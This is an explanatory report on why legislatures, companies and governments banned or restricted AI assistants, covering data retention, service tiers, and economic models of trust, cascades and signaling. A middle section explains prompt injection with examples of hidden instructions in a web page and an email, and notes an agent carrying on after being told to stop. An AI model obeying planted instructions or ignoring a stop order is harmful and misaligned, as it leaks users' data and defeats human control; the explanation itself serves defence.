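# Bans on AI assistants in legislatures, banks and militaries, and what they show about trust

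## What counts as a ban, and the risks it is meant to prevent

An AI assistant is software that answers questions, drafts documents or carries out tasks for a user. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, brought assistants into ordinary offices at the end of 2022, and within months employers began to limit how staff could use them. Legislatures, banks, armed forces and government agencies have since banned, paused or narrowed the use of these tools, though many later relaxed their rules. News reports tend to call all of these decisions bans, but the decisions differ greatly in what they forbid.

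In an early case, in June 2023, the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives, Catherine Szpindor, barred all House staff from using the free version of ChatGPT but allowed limited use of the paid one, ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month (*Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data*, 2023). Staff could try it for research and evaluation but not build it into their regular work. They could paste in only text that was already public, and they had to turn on privacy settings that OpenAI left off by default. She authorised no other language model.

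Szpindor preferred Plus because it had "important privacy features". But two months earlier, OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* had announced that all users were getting the setting she told staff to turn on. It kept conversations out of the visible history and out of model training, though OpenAI still stored each one for 30 days. The House may have had other reasons to favour paid accounts, but the notice to staff gave none.

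### Objects and forms of restriction

A ban can cover one level of a supplier's service and not another, as the House's did in 2023. Suppliers commonly sell a consumer tier to individuals, an enterprise tier to organisations under contract, and sometimes a government tier that meets official security requirements. The tier determines where the supplier stores data, who can see it and whether the supplier uses it to train later models. ChatGPT Plus is a consumer plan, so the House was distinguishing between levels of consumer service. OpenAI was still developing a business version at the time.

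A ban can be much narrower than a tier. In June 2026 Microsoft restricted its employees' use of one model, Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic, because Anthropic had begun to require that it keep users' data for a period, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (Babu, 2026). Microsoft employees could still use every other Claude model because the terms for those models did not allow Anthropic to keep users' data, according to The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*.

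The Swedish government blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers, but some staff could still reach both through an internal platform called Intric. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reported the block in October 2026, and InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Swedish broadcasters' reports, gives the details. The head of digitalisation at the Government Offices, which serve the country's ministries, said that working with tools whose developers had no formal agreement with the office could harm information security. Microsoft's Copilot also stayed available, and Axios' *Scoop* on the US House's 2024 ban of that product describes it as built on OpenAI's technology. The objection was apparently to the missing agreement and the direct access, since the models remained in use.

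A ban can also cover a feature. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off writing assistants and other built-in AI functions on members' and staff devices after its IT department concluded that it could not guarantee their safety, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). The OECD's incident database entry, *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), describes this as a precaution and reports no actual harm. Other bans cover a kind of action. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* prohibits using AI to fabricate quotes or to produce false statements in a member's name, whichever product the staffer uses.

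Restrictions take several forms as well:

- A total ban covers a whole class of tools. Samsung imposed one in 2023 after employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, as Canale and Soulis (2026) recount in *Detecting Shadow AI*.
- A temporary pause holds while a review runs. Microsoft's lawyers were still studying Anthropic's terms when the company held back Fable 5.
- A network block makes the tool unreachable from work machines, as in Sweden.
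- An approved list forbids everything that is not on it. The House list had one entry in 2023 and has since grown to include Copilot, Gemini and Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.
- A switched-off feature leaves the rest of the product in place, as in the European Parliament.
- Limits by role, place or task apply to some people, devices or uses only. Senate committee aides who handle classified material work under strict protocols of their own; the Swedish block applies to work computers; the House allowed research and evaluation.

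These forms differ in how much they depend on people obeying them. The House office told a reporter that its 2023 memo was best-practice guidance and not enforceable by law, according to FedScoop's *Congressional AI proponent Ted Lieu pushes back on ChatGPT restrictions*. Lieu, a California congressman with a computer science degree, objected that since the House had evidently decided ChatGPT was not a security threat, it had no business telling offices how to work with it. His argument is good as far as security goes, but Szpindor had also referred staff to guidance on accuracy, bias and copyright, which a privacy setting does not address.

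A network block is harder to ignore than a memo, but it does not cover private phones. Security specialists call staff use of unapproved AI tools "shadow AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reported in September 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the practice to persist, because employees take up new services faster than organisations can assess them. Assessing any ban therefore means considering both the use it stops and the use it leads staff to hide.

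### The path of a prompt

Most bans on chatbots aim to prevent data leakage, in which work information reaches people or systems that the institution has not approved. Suppose a legislator's aide pastes a constituent's letter about a disputed benefit payment into an assistant and asks for a two-line summary. The request, or prompt, goes to servers run by the supplier or its contractors. OpenAI, for example, stores consumer content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. If the institution has not approved those systems, the letter has leaked as soon as it reaches them, even if nobody there has read it. House cybersecurity officials reasoned this way about Copilot in 2024, when they warned of House data leaking to "non-House approved cloud services".

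**Retention.** The supplier then keeps the letter for some time. A chat in a personal ChatGPT account stays until the user deletes it, and OpenAI normally erases it within a further 30 days. Anthropic has the same 30-day rule for personal accounts but, according to *How long do you store my data?*, may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag a breach of its usage policy. Organisations that connect their own software to a model can get stricter terms. The strictest is zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises to keep neither prompt nor answer once it has processed the request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

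Until 2026, an institution could tell most of this from its service tier, but now the model matters too. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic by default keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, on every platform that offers those models, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. This is the rule Microsoft balked at. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption for some of these models.

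**Training.** OpenAI may use prompts from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, but by default it does not use prompts from its business products. The fear is that a later model could reproduce part of the constituent's letter for a stranger. Changing the setting afterwards only affects future training. Anthropic, for example, tells users that their data will remain in models it has already trained.

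A limited number of OpenAI employees and contractors may open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes a particular concern at Microsoft that people could gain access to flagged material during an investigation and that it could reach a rival company as a result.

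**Security breach.** An intruder who breaks into the supplier's systems might steal whatever the supplier keeps. A stolen password is also enough to open any conversations saved in that account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts to misuse the company's models involved credentials stolen from business customers.

**Legal demands.** A court can order a company to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve certain chat logs that it would otherwise have erased, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The order came in a copyright case over the use of The New York Times' articles. OpenAI later had to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November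 2024. The sample excluded customers of its business and education products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), but an aide's conversations on ChatGPT Plus could have been included.

**Connected applications.** Many assistants can now read a user's mailbox, calendar or shared files, and some pass material to other companies' tools. An aide may paste in only one letter, but the assistant may search a whole folder to answer the question. Enterprise customers can decide which internal sources to connect, as OpenAI's business terms set out, but someone in the institution has to make that decision well.

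The service tier therefore determines whether the provider trains on an institution's data, and largely determines how long the data is kept. In at least one large lawsuit, it also determined whether data was exposed to the court. It does little to protect against a stolen password or a carelessly connected mailbox. An institution also cannot easily take back data it has shared. After staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded residents' personal data to public AI websites, the council banned those sites and asked OpenAI to delete the files. According to Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, OpenAI had not confirmed the deletion by June 2026.

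### Prompt injection and agents

A different kind of risk comes from what the assistant reads. Suppose the aide asks for a summary of a café's web page. The owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to praise the carrot cake. The aide cannot see this line, but the model reads it and may recommend the cake in its summary.

This is called prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them against its user's interest. It works because the model receives the aide's request and the café's page together as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's instructions from text that only looks like them. Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which assistants with tools followed planted instructions in a substantial share of cases.

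With a chatbot, the result is usually a bad answer, which the aide may still catch. An agent is an assistant that can act by itself, for example by running code, sending email or changing records. Canale and Soulis describe a loop in which the model proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses what to do next. The agent acts with its user's privileges, so it can open any file the user can.

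An incoming email could contain a hidden line like the one on the café's page, but with an instruction to send the last ten messages in the inbox to an outside address. An agent with access to the mailbox may comply, and the data would then leak even though the supplier kept all its promises about storage and training.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of a system that carries on after its user has told it to stop. An agent that misreads a request might delete a folder or alter a benefit record, and zero data retention would not prevent either. This is why restrictions on agents mostly concern what the software does, rather than where data goes, which is the main concern with chatbots. An institution can reasonably allow a chatbot and forbid an agent that runs on the same model.

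The two concerns can conflict. Anthropic defends its 30-day retention partly by arguing that destructive behaviour by agents, such as using stolen credentials, is hard to detect without records that span many sessions. An institution that insists on zero retention lowers the risk of a leak from the supplier, but may also make a misbehaving agent harder to notice. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced ways around this in 2026. Anthropic's would let customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, while OpenAI's would send the company only a narrow warning signal without the text behind it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) noted that subscribers to consumer plans, including Plus, would not get OpenAI's system.

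### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an attitude, here an institution's willingness to rely on a tool and its supplier. Trustworthiness is how reliable, honest and competent the tool and supplier are, whatever anyone believes about them. An institution can act only on perceived trustworthiness, its own estimate, which can be too high or too low. In 2023 the House trusted ChatGPT Plus with public text but did not trust the free version with anything, though both had the safeguard it relied on.

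Assurance is evidence, usually from an outside party's checks, that a system meets stated requirements. A common example is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Good assurance should help people's trust in a system match how trustworthy it is, but only for the requirements that someone checked. A supplier with excellent storage controls may still sell an assistant that invents quotations or follows instructions hidden in the text it reads.

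An official then has to decide whether the evidence is enough. In this formal decision, called authorisation, the official allows a system to handle a given class of data and accepts the risk that remains. The Committee on House Administration's provisional approval of ChatGPT Plus for non-sensitive data was a modest example. The House set up a general procedure for evaluating AI tools the following year, as the committee's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) describes.

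The evidence on bans has three questions to answer:

1. What can an outsider infer from a ban about how trustworthy the institution thinks the tool is, when a missing contract or simple caution could produce the same rule?
2. Do bans match the risks that experiments and incidents have shown, both for lost data and for wrong actions?
3. What evidence from certification, testing and audit could justify lifting them?

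## What can be inferred from a ban in theory

Outsiders usually learn that an institution has banned an assistant, but not what the institution thought of it. To infer the opinion from the decision, they need a theory of how institutions turn opinions into decisions. Management research and philosophy explain what it means to trust a tool or its supplier, and economics explains when it makes sense to act on that trust and what others can learn from the decision.

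### Trust and perceived risk

A standard account of trust in management research comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It depends partly on how ready someone is to trust in general, and partly on three qualities they see in the other party:

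- **Ability** is skill in a particular domain. Someone may be excellent at analysis and hopeless with customers, so ability at one task is weak evidence of ability at another.
- **Benevolence** is goodwill towards the party that trusts, over and above any wish to profit from it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. People judge it from past conduct, from what others report and from whether words match actions.

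An institution that bans an assistant might doubt the assistant's ability, or the supplier's benevolence or integrity. If it fears that an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an email, it doubts the agent's ability. If it suspects the supplier of wanting its documents for training, it doubts the supplier's benevolence. If it thinks the supplier may not delete files as promised, it doubts the supplier's integrity, and improving the model will not resolve that doubt.

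The account fits suppliers better than it fits software. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to parties that seem to act by choice. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A company can choose whether to honour a contract, but a model that invents a quotation arguably does not choose to do so. Most philosophical work on trust also concerns trust between people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some philosophers extend the idea to institutions. It seems safest to describe a tool only in terms of ability and to reserve benevolence and integrity for its supplier.

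A ban can also occur without any of these doubts. In this model, people weigh their trust against the risk they see in the situation, and go ahead only if the trust is greater. Higher stakes can therefore produce a ban with no change in trust. When the US House limited ChatGPT Plus to public text, its opinion of OpenAI was presumably the same for public and private text, but a leak of private text would have done more damage. Mayer and colleagues say that the question "Do you trust them?" must always be followed by "trust them to do what?"

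Permission is also ambiguous evidence of trust, because people can cooperate with someone they distrust if outside controls would punish bad behaviour. An institution that lifts a ban after signing a contract may not have changed its opinion of the tool and may be relying on the contract's penalties. Institutions also ban some tools because of a missing agreement, the supplier's home country or politics, which may have little to do with how well the tools work.

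In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust has value to the people who place it only if they place it well. They should therefore base it on evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation that bears on the particular claim or promise at issue. Other people's trust is no substitute, because they may trust or distrust wrongly. For example, professional investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused their children a sound measles vaccine.

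Her argument applies to distrust as much as to trust. A ban is direct evidence only about the institution that imposed it, and is evidence about the tool to the extent that the institution examined it or knew something about it that outsiders do not.

### The decision rule and the effect of blame

An institution that wants only the best result on average should ban a tool if *p* × *L* > *B*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the benefit of use. This assumes that a ban removes both the harm and the benefit, which is not quite true if staff keep using the tool in secret.

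Suppose that over a year, a tool has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss and saves $500,000 worth of staff time. The expected loss is $200,000, so the institution should allow the tool. At a 5% chance, the expected loss would equal the savings. An outsider who knew the potential loss and the savings, and knew that the institution bans a tool only when the expected loss exceeds the savings, could conclude from a ban that the institution put the chance above 5%.

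In practice, an official makes the decision and may lose their job if there is a leak. The benefit is a few minutes saved each day by a great many people, none of whom will give the official credit. Suppose the official therefore counts only a fifth of the benefit, or $100,000. The expected loss of $200,000 is larger than that, so the official bans a tool that would have left the institution $300,000 better off on average.

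Blame also changes what an outsider can infer from a ban. This official would be indifferent at a 1% chance of loss, so the ban shows only that the official put the chance above 1%. The same ban could come from a careful institution that thinks the tool is dangerous or from a nervous official who thinks it is fairly safe. Conversely, an official whose superiors are eager to adopt AI might give the loss too little weight and approve something unsafe.

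Economists have modelled how concern for reputation can distort managers' decisions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) cites work by Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager copies an earlier manager to protect a reputation for competence. It also cites Zwiebel, who showed that judging managers against their peers can keep them using an inferior industry standard. These mathematical models show that such distortion is possible, but they don't measure how often it leads to bans on AI assistants.

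### The value of waiting

The rule above compares a lasting ban with lasting permission, but an institution can lift a ban later. Banning first may make sense if the institution expects to learn something soon.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the 2% risk comes from the institution's uncertainty about the tool, which it thinks has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe tool has a 10% chance of causing the $10 million loss over a one-year licence, and a safe tool has none. Suppose too that the danger comes in the first few days, because staff upload their old files then and nobody can get them back.

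If the institution allows the tool at once, it gains an average of $300,000 over the year, which is the $500,000 benefit less the $200,000 expected loss. If it first waits a month for a review that reveals whether the tool is safe, it has an 80% chance of adopting the tool, avoids the loss and misses a month of benefit. Before the cost of the review, waiting is worth about $367,000 on average, and it remains the better choice as long as the review takes less than three months.

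The result depends heavily on when the danger comes. If the risk builds up evenly over the year, the benefit of each month's use outweighs that month's risk. The institution should then allow the tool during the review and switch it off if the review goes badly. Waiting is most valuable when harm comes early and is permanent, as with leaked data.

An institution can therefore reasonably pause the use of a tool it believes is probably safe. Outsiders should infer less from a pause with a review and an end date than from a ban that continues after the review.

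The example leaves out a drawback of waiting. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can delay a decision, each has a reason to wait and learn from whoever goes first. If everyone waits, nobody learns much. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, describes a similar problem in hiring. When some kinds of applicants stay away from an employer, the employer never gets the data that might correct its low opinion of them. An institution that bans a tool likewise produces no record of how the tool performs there, unless it tests the tool separately.

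### One ban and ten bans

How much one institution's ban should change an outsider's opinion of a tool depends on how much more often institutions ban unsafe tools than safe ones. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a tool is unsafe. Suppose 90% of institutions would ban an unsafe tool, and 60% would ban a safe one out of caution, fear of blame or lack of a contract. If there were 1,000 such tools, each judged by one institution, institutions would ban 270 of the 300 unsafe ones and 420 of the 700 safe ones. Unsafe tools would account for 270 of the 690 bans, or 39%. After seeing one ban, the outsider should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to 39%.

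With the same figures, an approval is much more informative than a ban. Institutions allow 310 of the 1,000 tools, and only 30 of those are unsafe, so one approval should lower the estimated chance that a tool is unsafe from 30% to about 10%. When most institutions ban by default, approvals therefore deserve more attention than bans.

Blame makes bans less informative by raising the share of institutions that ban safe tools. If that share were 85% instead of 60%, a single ban would raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the tool is unsafe only from 30% to 31%.

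Many bans together can still be strong evidence if they are independent. In the original example, an institution is 1.5 times as likely to ban an unsafe tool as a safe one, so each ban multiplies the odds that the tool is unsafe by 1.5. Ten independent bans raise the odds from 3 to 7 to about 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If nine of the ten institutions copied the first, their bans add no evidence, and the probability stays near 39%. If three made their own assessments and seven copied, the probability is about 59%.

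Bans by different institutions are not independent evidence if they rest on the same information, even if no institution copied another. If ten institutions each react to the same press report of one leak, their ten decisions rest on a single piece of evidence. Several large banks restricted ChatGPT within weeks of one another in early 2023, but the number of banks does not show how many separate assessments they made.

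### Information cascades

Copying can be rational for each institution, even when it leads them all to the wrong decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which it makes sense for people to follow those who decided before them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

Their simplest model also applies to institutions. In it, a tool is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Institutions decide one after another, each with some private evidence that is right more often than wrong. Each can see what the earlier ones decided, but not why.

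1. The first institution follows its own evidence, so the others can work out what that evidence was.
2. The second does the same if its evidence agrees with the first one's decision. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both reject the tool, the third rejects it even if its own evidence is favourable, because two rejections outweigh one good finding.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, since the third would have rejected the tool anyway. It is in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after it.

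Cascades begin quickly. Even if each institution's evidence is barely better than a coin toss, there is more than a 99.9% chance that a cascade begins within ten decisions. Cascades are also often wrong. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, a good tool still has about a 19% chance of ending up rejected by everyone. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, describes the outcome as a complete blockage of learning.

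The order of decisions matters too. If the first institution to decide is even slightly better informed than the rest, every later institution defers to it, so ten bans can reflect only one assessment. A respected bank or security agency that decides early could cause this unintentionally.

Bikhchandani and colleagues quote a political scientist's account of how American primary voters take cues from one another: "25,000 solid New Hampshirites (probably) can't be too far wrong." O'Neill rejects a very similar claim, that 50,000 buyers of a brand of biscuit cannot be wrong, saying they certainly can. In the cascade model, both could be partly right. The early voters' choices are evidence that later voters can reasonably learn from. But once voters start copying, further votes add nothing new, so the size of the crowd is a poor guide to how much evidence is behind its choice.

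A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on the evidence of the first few institutions, however many have joined since. One public finding can be enough to make the next institution consult its own evidence again. In the example with evidence that is right 75% of the time, the chance of settling on the correct choice is 81% with no public information. It rises to 86% with an average of one public finding per 1,000 decisions, and to 98% with ten per 1,000. But a weak finding released before anyone has decided can leave some later institutions worse off, because the first institution's decision then reveals less about its own evidence.

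It would help if institutions published their evidence along with their bans. In the model, when everyone can see the private evidence as well as the decisions, contrary findings accumulate and eventually correct a mistaken majority.

Bans on AI assistants only partly fit the model, which assumes that institutions watch one another without talking and that nobody punishes an institution for acting differently. Security officers talk to their counterparts elsewhere, and a regulator may ask a bank why it allows something its rivals forbid. Fear of a regulator could produce identical bans without a cascade. Those bans would be harder to reverse, because new evidence about the tool would not remove the fear.

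### Lemons and costly signals

An institution may also refuse tools when it thinks most of them are safe but cannot tell which. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic analysis of this problem, with used cars as its example ("lemon" is slang for a bad car). Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers do not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then have little reason to sell.

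In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times its quality to the buyer, so every sale ought to benefit both sides. But at any price up to 2, owners offer only cars whose quality is no higher than the price. The average quality on offer is half the price, so the average car is worth only three quarters of its price to a buyer. Raising the price above 2 brings in no better cars, so nobody buys at any price.

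The same problem faces an institution deciding whether to adopt AI tools. Suppose 70% of the tools on offer are safe and would each bring it $500,000, while the other 30% would each cost it a net $1.5 million. If it cannot tell them apart, it loses an average of $100,000 for each tool it adopts, so it does best to refuse them all. An institution can therefore ban every tool while believing that most of them are safe. If a perfectly reliable certificate identified the safe tools, the institution could adopt only those and gain an average of $350,000 for each tool on offer.

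Suppliers suffer too, because a company that spends heavily on safety gets little reward if buyers judge it by the market average. Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller. Brand names let customers retaliate by no longer buying. Licences and diplomas certify a level of skill, though Akerlof adds that the certifying body must be credible.

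Spence's paper explains that a signal, such as a certificate, can separate good from bad only if it costs the bad more to send. In his example, employers pay 2 to workers who have at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and more productive workers half as much. If employers require 1.5 units, meeting the requirement costs a more productive worker 0.75 and a less productive worker 1.5. Because it raises pay by 1, only the more productive worker gains by meeting it. Employers can then tell the two apart, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything.

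Any bar between 1 and 2 separates the productive workers from the others equally well. Everyone studies if the bar is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes the productive workers study much more.

The same conditions apply to certification of AI tools. A certificate that any supplier could get for the same fee and effort would give a buyer no information, while a needlessly demanding one would burden good suppliers without telling buyers anything more. The certificate also has to cover the quality that matters to the buyer. Spence notes that a signal may work for one kind of job and not another. Similarly, an audit of data storage does not show whether a tool resists prompt injection.

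Spence's condition also helps interpret the ban itself. Suppose, as before, that the tool offers a $500,000 benefit and carries a possible $10 million loss. An institution that puts the chance of loss at 2% gives up $300,000 on average by banning it, whereas one that puts the chance at 8% gains $300,000. Because banning costs the confident institution more, a ban helps an outsider tell the two apart. It no longer does so if the decision rests with an official who fears blame and counts only $100,000 of the benefit, since that official would prefer a ban in both cases. A ban is also uninformative if the institution had little use for the tool.

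Some buyers can judge a tool without relying on certificates. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models a market in which some employers can judge applicants directly, though imperfectly, and hire good workers who have not signaled their ability. By analogy, a large bank with its own testing team might approve an uncertified tool that a small town council should refuse. The bank's approval would be valuable evidence for the council if the council planned to use the tool in similar ways.

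An experiment suggests that people do not behave quite as the lemons model predicts. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave participants a pool of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Over ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of the systems. Those who knew nothing about the quality of individual systems used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common, whereas the lemons model predicts that suspicion of poor systems would make the market collapse.

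Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of its data. This helped them avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but they did not delegate more decisions overall. Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with full delegation. The participants were individuals making small choices, and an institution with a security department may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that good assurance alone would end unjustified bans.

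### Observations that would test the signal reading

On the signal reading, a ban is evidence that a tool is less trustworthy than outsiders had thought. Outsiders can sometimes observe several things that bear on whether this is true.

| What to look at | Supports the signal reading | Undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | The institution cites its own test or an incident | It cites other institutions' bans, or gives no reason |
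| Scope | The ban covers the uses where harm would be worst | The ban ignores differences in risk between uses |
| Cost | The institution gives up a tool it had good use for | It had little use for the tool anyway |
| Responsibility | The person who decides answers for lost benefits as well as for leaks | The person who decides answers only for leaks |
| Timing | Institutions with separate evidence reach the same decision | Bans follow one prominent ban or news story |
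| Reversal | The ban ends after a fix or a favourable test | The ban ends because others lifted theirs, with no new evidence |

Few of these are conclusive alone. For example, an institution may give no reason because its evidence is secret. Bans close together may reflect a flaw that the institutions all discovered at once. A ban that ends when the supplier signs a contract is hard to classify, since the contract may have changed the supplier's conduct or merely satisfied a rule.

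The most direct test would be to estimate how often institutions ban unsafe tools and how often they ban safe ones, the two rates in the Bayesian example. A banned tool causes few incidents where nobody uses it, so researchers would need to measure its safety elsewhere, such as in controlled tests or from incidents at organisations that kept it. If the two rates were nearly equal, a ban would be almost no evidence about the tool's safety, however many institutions had imposed one.

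## Case histories of data-security bans and how they were lifted

Leaked notices and press statements often show why an institution banned an assistant, exactly what the ban covered and how it ended, but seldom what the institution found when it examined the tool. In the best-documented cases, institutions worried about data leaks. Most of these cases ended with staff using an assistant again, though often a different product.

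### The US House of Representatives

The House's 2023 rules let staff try ChatGPT Plus on public text. In early guidance, the House Digital Service also told offices not to share internal documents, including draft bills, speeches and press releases, with AI tools, according to the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency*.

In March 2024 the House banned Microsoft's Copilot. Szpindor called it "unauthorized for House use" in a notice and said her office would remove and block it on all House Windows devices, according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot*. The stated reason was the risk of House data leaking to cloud services the House had not approved. Her office told Axios that the ban applied to the commercial version and that it would evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one.

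The House banned Copilot but allowed ChatGPT Plus, even though Copilot ran on OpenAI's technology. One plausible explanation is that staffers had to paste text into ChatGPT, whereas the paid versions of Copilot worked inside Word, Outlook and other programs that already held House documents.

The House reversed itself eighteen months later, in September 2025, when Speaker Mike Johnson announced that it would give staff Copilot, with up to 6,000 licences for a year. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, members and staff would get a basic chatbot, and a limited number in each office would get M365 Copilot, which can connect to a user's email and stored files. Technical staff had been testing the products since June.

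The House said the chatbot would have "heightened legal and data protections". FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reports that it also pointed to a review of more than two years, in which a working group tried ChatGPT with dozens of offices and officials looked at several other tools. Neither Axios nor FedScoop gives a test result or explains the new protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, adds that officials thought Copilot more secure because the House already ran on Microsoft software and its work could stay inside one system. That reasoning responds fairly directly to the 2024 objection about unapproved clouds.

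Johnson's reasons had little to do with security. He said that the United States "can and must win the AI race" and that AI would bring extraordinary savings. AI companies were offering the government their products for $1 at the time, and Szpindor told offices that the House was considering such offers. The House had also committed itself to AI before the Copilot tests began. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* describes how the House rules for the Congress that opened in January 2025 called for the chamber to keep bringing AI into its operations, with guardrails.

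The rollout was gradual. At a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation, the chair reported that 150 members' offices had licences and that every office could have them from January 2026. By August 2026, roughly half the 6,000 licences were in use, and the House had extended the deal. House offices spend more of their own money on ChatGPT, which accounted for nine of every ten dollars of visible AI spending in the year to March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis cited in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026). This figure is a poor measure of use because offices don't need to buy tools that the House supplies centrally.

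The House still forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions with AI or let it finalise legislation. The Post's reporters found nobody who knew of the House or Senate formally disciplining a staffer for breaking the rules, and most staff they interviewed did not know what the rules were. One aide had loaded years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account, the kind of exposure that rules about service tiers are meant to prevent. Some members are stricter and have banned AI in their own offices, according to *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026).

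In the summer of 2026, a staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's answer, time stamp included, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The mistake had nothing to do with data leakage, so using an approved cloud would not have prevented it.

A tool's absence from the House list may also mean very little. Wilson, a former House committee staffer now at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that every product goes through the same review, whatever its risk. Wilson said that approvals often take more than a year and that some suppliers never get a formal answer. Wilson argued that these delays "do not make the House more secure" and asked for $500,000 for more reviewers and a faster route for low-risk tools. Wilson was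 lobbying for a reform, and a slow review may sometimes catch a problem. But if this account is right, many unapproved tools have simply not been assessed yet.

Congress's research service is worried about accuracy. The acting Librarian of Congress, whose institution houses the service, told the same subcommittee that the service could not accept a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson objected that no AI system can meet a standard of perfect accuracy, and that the service has a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries. This dispute is about what trust researchers call ability, so no data-protection agreement could settle it.

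### The WhatsApp notice

In June 2025, while technical staff were starting to test Copilot, the House banned the messaging service WhatsApp from staff devices. According to the notice, quoted in *House of Representatives Bans WhatsApp* (Schneier, 2025), the Office of Cybersecurity had deemed WhatsApp "a high risk to users" because it was not transparent about how it protects data, did not encrypt stored data and posed other potential security risks.

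The Copilot notice had used nearly the same formula. It also cited the Office of Cybersecurity and called the product a risk to users because of what happens to data. Apparently the House has a standard way of excluding software whose handling of data it cannot vouch for, and applied it to an AI product one year and a messaging service the next. The Copilot ban is therefore weak evidence of what the House thinks about AI itself.

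### The US Senate

The Senate never had a comparable ban on the main chatbots. In 2023 it rated ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat a "moderate" risk and allowed them only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In October 2025 it set up two tiers of assessment, one for tools that handle non-sensitive data and another for those that handle official Senate data.

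In March 2026 the chief information officer under the Senate sergeant at arms, whose office runs the chamber's computers, approved Copilot Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise, but not Claude, for use with Senate data. Wilson told FedScoop that the three were the first tools to pass the second tier.

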